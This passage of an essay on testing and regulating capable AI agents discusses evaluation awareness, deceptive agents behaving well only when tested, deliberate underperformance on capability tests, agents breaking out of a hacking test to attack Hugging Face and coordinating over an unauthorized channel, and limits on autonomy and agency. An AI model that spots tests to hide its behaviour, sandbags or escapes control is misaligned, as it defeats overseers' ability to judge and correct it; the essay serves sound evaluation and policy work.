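Step 5 depends on evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 models records of conversations and agent runs, 413 from tests and 333 from ordinary use, and asked which were which. A model's score is the chance that it rates a random test record as more test-like than a random record of ordinary use, so guessing would give 50%. The models scored between 76% and 89%, with Claude Opus 4.6 the highest. In each family of closed models, the newest model did best.

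These scores show that models can recognise tests when asked, but Li and colleagues did not measure whether models consider the possibility unprompted. Tests may also be easier to recognise in this collection than in a long planning task. The test records are mostly short questions and answers, while the ordinary records include many programming sessions, so a model could partly rely on the kind of task. The writing style of the model that produced a record also affected the ratings, and every model rated Claude Opus 4.5's conversations as the most like ordinary use.

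A deceptive agent would not need to be very accurate at telling tests from real use, however, because it could treat every doubtful case as a test and behave well. Evaluators would then learn little from tests, though the agent would also pass up many real opportunities to misbehave.

Some models remark, without being asked, that they might be undergoing a test. Li and colleagues cite Anthropic's report on Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the rate of such remarks rose from 20% to 80% during training. They also cite work by Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception, in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned about being tested in up to a third of runs. A rise in remarks could mean that a model recognises more tests or only that it mentions them more often. Models that don't reason in writing make such remarks less than 1% of the time, so the absence of a remark isn't evidence that a model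 failed to recognise a test.

The evidence that models act on this recognition, as step 6 requires, is weaker. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites two findings. Sheshadri and colleagues found that only 5 of 25 models differed by more than one percentage point in how often they complied with requests when they thought they were being observed and when they didn't. Knecht and colleagues found that models behave much the same whether or not they say they are in a test. However, Li and colleagues cite several experiments in which researchers changed a model's safety-related behaviour by altering the internal activity that represents being tested. The capability in step 5 therefore seems to be developing ahead of the propensity in step 6. This doesn't refute the argument, which is about more capable agents than these.

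Evaluators have already faced both of the tester's bad options. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) reports that one outside evaluator declined to give a verdict on a frontier model's alignment because the model so often remarked that it was in a test. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 began inside a hacking test. OpenAI's agents broke out of the test, whereas step 6 implies that they would behave well in order to pass. The breakout revealed a dangerous tendency that, according to the argument, testing is unlikely to uncover, but it also harmed an outside company.

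### What a test can still tell

One reply to the argument is that a test loses its usefulness gradually. Suppose 20% of agents of some kind would take a real opportunity to escape. These dangerous agents pass a staged test only if they recognise that it is staged, while the harmless 80% always pass.

| Chance that a dangerous agent recognises the test | Chance that an agent that passed is dangerous |
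|---|---|
| 0% | 0% |
| 50% | 11% |
| 90% | 18% |
| 100% | 20% |

If an agent recognises tests 50% of the time, passing one still nearly halves the estimated danger. Even if it recognises them 90% of the time, passing ten independent tests would reduce the estimate to about 8%. But the tests are unlikely to be independent, since an agent that has worked out how testers stage one opportunity will probably recognise the next. Cohen told the Center for AI Policy that staging would work for a while, but that years of research showing its success would become irrelevant once an agent saw through it.

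Evaluators can still learn from a failed test when a pass is no longer informative. The exception, which Li and colleagues point out, is that a model may misbehave because it has noticed that its actions in a simulation have no consequences. Evaluators could measure how well models recognise tests to find out when passes stop being informative, but this works only as long as the models answer honestly, and evaluators can't assume that they do.

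Another reply is that evaluators can examine the model's internal activations. Heidari and colleagues trained probes on six open models with 7 to 49 billion parameters, using 16 pairs of prompts that told the model it was talking to either a real user or an AI evaluator. In every model, the best probe ranked a test prompt above an ordinary one more than 70% of the time. But at most 6.1% of each model's answers showed any sign that it suspected a test, and the probes were almost useless for predicting which ones.

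This could mean that the models recognise tests without saying so, or that the probes pick up something else, such as the difference in style between benchmark questions and real users' messages. When Heidari and colleagues pushed a model's activity in the direction of "evaluator", the model talked more about tests, so the signal is at least somewhat related to the idea of being tested. They also found the signal in models that had only learned to continue text, before any training as assistants. A model can therefore represent the difference between tests and ordinary use without any motive to deceive. For the same reason, a probe that detects recognition doesn't show what the agent would do with a real opportunity.

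### What a ban would have to measure

Supporters of the ban argue that tests won't reveal an agent's propensities, but the ban depends on the agent's design and capability. Critics are therefore only partly right if they object that the ban requires measuring what its supporters say nobody can measure. In the interview, Cohen proposes a list of capabilities that would indicate an ability to escape control, along with estimates of the resources needed to train such an agent. He accepts that the law would also stop some harmless systems.

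If a high score on a capability test would lead to a ban, an agent whose goals depend on being released has an incentive to score low. A limit on training resources avoids this problem because regulators can check it without the agent's cooperation. The usual measure is the number of calculations used in training, roughly 6 × N × D for a model with N parameters trained on D tokens. For Llama 3.1, with 405 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, this is about 4 × 10²⁵. That is above the 10²⁵ threshold at which the EU's AI Act presumes that a model has "high impact capabilities", although few people would expect this model, released in 2024, to escape human control.

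Osogami (2025), in *AI Agents Should be Regulated*, objects that training calculations are a poor measure of agents that get much of their ability from reasoning while they run. Results on ARC-AGI-3 support this objection, since GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games nearly tripled when OpenAI changed two settings in the harness, without further training. A limit on training would have to be low enough to account for such gains, so it would block even more systems that are harmless.

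The disagreement is about who has to prove what. Cohen wants developers to show that a very capable planner is safe before they build it. Someone who doubts step 3 will want evidence that language models behave like ideal maximizers before accepting a ban. If the argument is right, tests on the most capable agents won't provide that evidence.

### Harder tests of capability

Evaluators can still improve tests of what a planner can do. Karnofsky proposes "limit evals", the hardest tests of a dangerous capability that anyone could in principle run and use within about a year. In one example, a model guides an amateur through a safe task as difficult as making a chemical or biological weapon. In another, cybersecurity experts use a model to attack consenting partners. He mentions a precedent, the Nth Country Experiment, in which an American weapons laboratory asked physicists with new doctorates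 to design a nuclear weapon without classified information.

A limit eval also helps evaluators design tests that are easier to run. If a model can't do something that the full task requires, it will presumably fail the full task, so nobody needs to run the full task. This reasoning fails if the model deliberately does badly on the easier test. Passing the easier test is much weaker evidence about how the model would do on the full task. Even a model that passes the limit eval might be unable to cause harm in the real world, but evaluators would have no practical way to find out. Karnofsky argues that developers should then assume that the model probably can cause harm.

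His paper has no limit eval for planning. Long research projects, the nearest substitute, might take months to show results. Coefficient Giving wants tests that are difficult even for the world's best experts and take them days or more. To get a high score, a model should have to find the necessary subtasks, work out how they depend on one another and complete them without supervision. A high score should be convincing evidence of a serious danger, whereas many existing tests can only show that a danger is absent. The funder also favors tests that give graded scores rather than a pass or fail, and that compare models with both professionals and novices. The abilities it wants tested include adapting to unfamiliar environments with opponents.

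### An example and its cost

A test of this kind could set the ambitious goal of building a profitable chain of shops within three simulated years, in competition with an established chain. The participant receives a company, some money and 60 pages of newly written laws for an invented country, but no list of steps. The rival chain bids for the same sites and responds to what the participant does. In half of the runs, the country changes its permit rules without warning after the participant has signed the first leases. The participant may not restart, and the evaluators count questions and inspections separately from commitments such as leases.

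The score would be 0 for a company that does nothing and 100 for the median expert, with no upper limit. To discourage participants from running the company down at the end, the simulator would continue for two more simulated years before calculating the company's value. An expert in retail expansion might need 40 hours for a run. Each expert could take part only once, because knowing the laws would be an advantage the next time. The table shows what a modest human baseline would cost.

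| Part of the baseline | People or runs | Hours each | Expert-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full runs: 3 markets, with and without the change of rules, 10 experts each | 60 | 40 | 2,400 |
| Practice with the controls | 60 | 4 | 240 |
| Short tasks that require the same knowledge but no planning | 60 | 6 | 360 |
| Human experts in the role of the rival, to check the program that usually plays it | 12 | 40 | 480 |
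| Total | | | 3,480 |

This is about two years of full-time work for one person, not counting the work of building the simulator and recruiting novices. The results would still not be very precise. If experts' scores had a standard deviation of 30 points, the standard error of the difference in mean score between the 30 runs with a rule change and the 30 without would be nearly 8 points. Evaluators could reliably detect only a drop of about 22 points or more. Detecting a drop half that size would take four times as many full runs, or 9,600 hours.

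A model would immediately recognise this as a test, since the country doesn't exist. That matters less here than in a test of propensity, because a model can pretend to be harmless without scoring low on a shop simulation. But it would have a reason to underperform if a high score triggered restrictions. Coefficient Giving points to research in which further training efficiently restored abilities that researchers had hidden behind a password. However, those models weren't planning to resist the training, whereas the agents in Cohen's argument might be.

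### Limits on autonomy and on agency

Osogami, a researcher at IBM, would limit how long an agent may act without a person, whatever its capability. Under his simplest rule, once there is enough evidence that all sequences of up to T − 1 actions carry very low risk, agents may take T actions in a row before a person has to step in. Developers would submit a list of permitted actions, the proposed limit and their evidence that shorter sequences are safe. They could count only actions that affect the outside world, such as sending an email, not steps of reasoning. For groups of agents, the limit would apply to their connected actions combined.

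Regulators can apply this rule by counting actions, without knowing what an agent wants or how well it plans. But they could never test all sequences. With 20 possible actions at each step, there are about 10 trillion sequences of ten actions (20¹⁰). Even if 3,000 sample runs pass without a serious incident, the true rate could be as high as one in 1,000 runs, at 95% confidence. The rule also assumes that an agent that is safe for T − 1 actions won't suddenly become dangerous at the next one. Osogami himself warns that an agent might behave harmlessly until a date it has chosen in advance, in which case evidence from shorter runs would be misleading.

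Actions are also hard to count, because one action can start a program that makes thousands of changes. The agents that attacked Hugging Face used an unauthorized message board, so a limit on each agent would not have limited the group. Osogami acknowledges that he has no solution for agents that cooperate by chance, and that making agents stop reliably at the limit is an open problem. He intends the rule to slow the growth of autonomy. It would greatly hinder a project like the translation of Bun, although a person did watch and redirect the agents in that project.

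*Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* (Boddy and Joseph, 2025) proposes measuring agency, which it treats as separate from intelligence, instead of counting actions. It divides agency into preference rigidity (how firmly a system keeps its preferences across tasks), independent operation (how far it proceeds without asking people) and goal persistence (how it keeps pursuing a goal despite obstacles). Probes would measure each quality from the model's internal activity, and "agency sliders" would turn it up or down. Regulators could then require tests before release, set limits for each industry and impose an absolute ceiling, while insurers could charge more for systems with high agency.

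This proposal addresses propensity, the part of Cohen's argument that behavioural tests can't settle. An agent would also find it harder to fake its internal activity than its answers. But Boddy and Joseph had not yet tested the proposal, and Heidari and colleagues had trouble matching a probe to behaviour even for the much simpler concept of being in a test. If Soares is right that long tasks require persistence, a low limit on goal persistence would also make agents worse at legitimate long projects. Boddy and Joseph suggest giving agents that run critical infrastructure high persistence, combined with low independence and flexible preferences.

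Probes also measure only the model, and a harness can add persistence that the model lacks. A regulator who relied on the sliders could therefore approve a system with much more agency than its score suggests.
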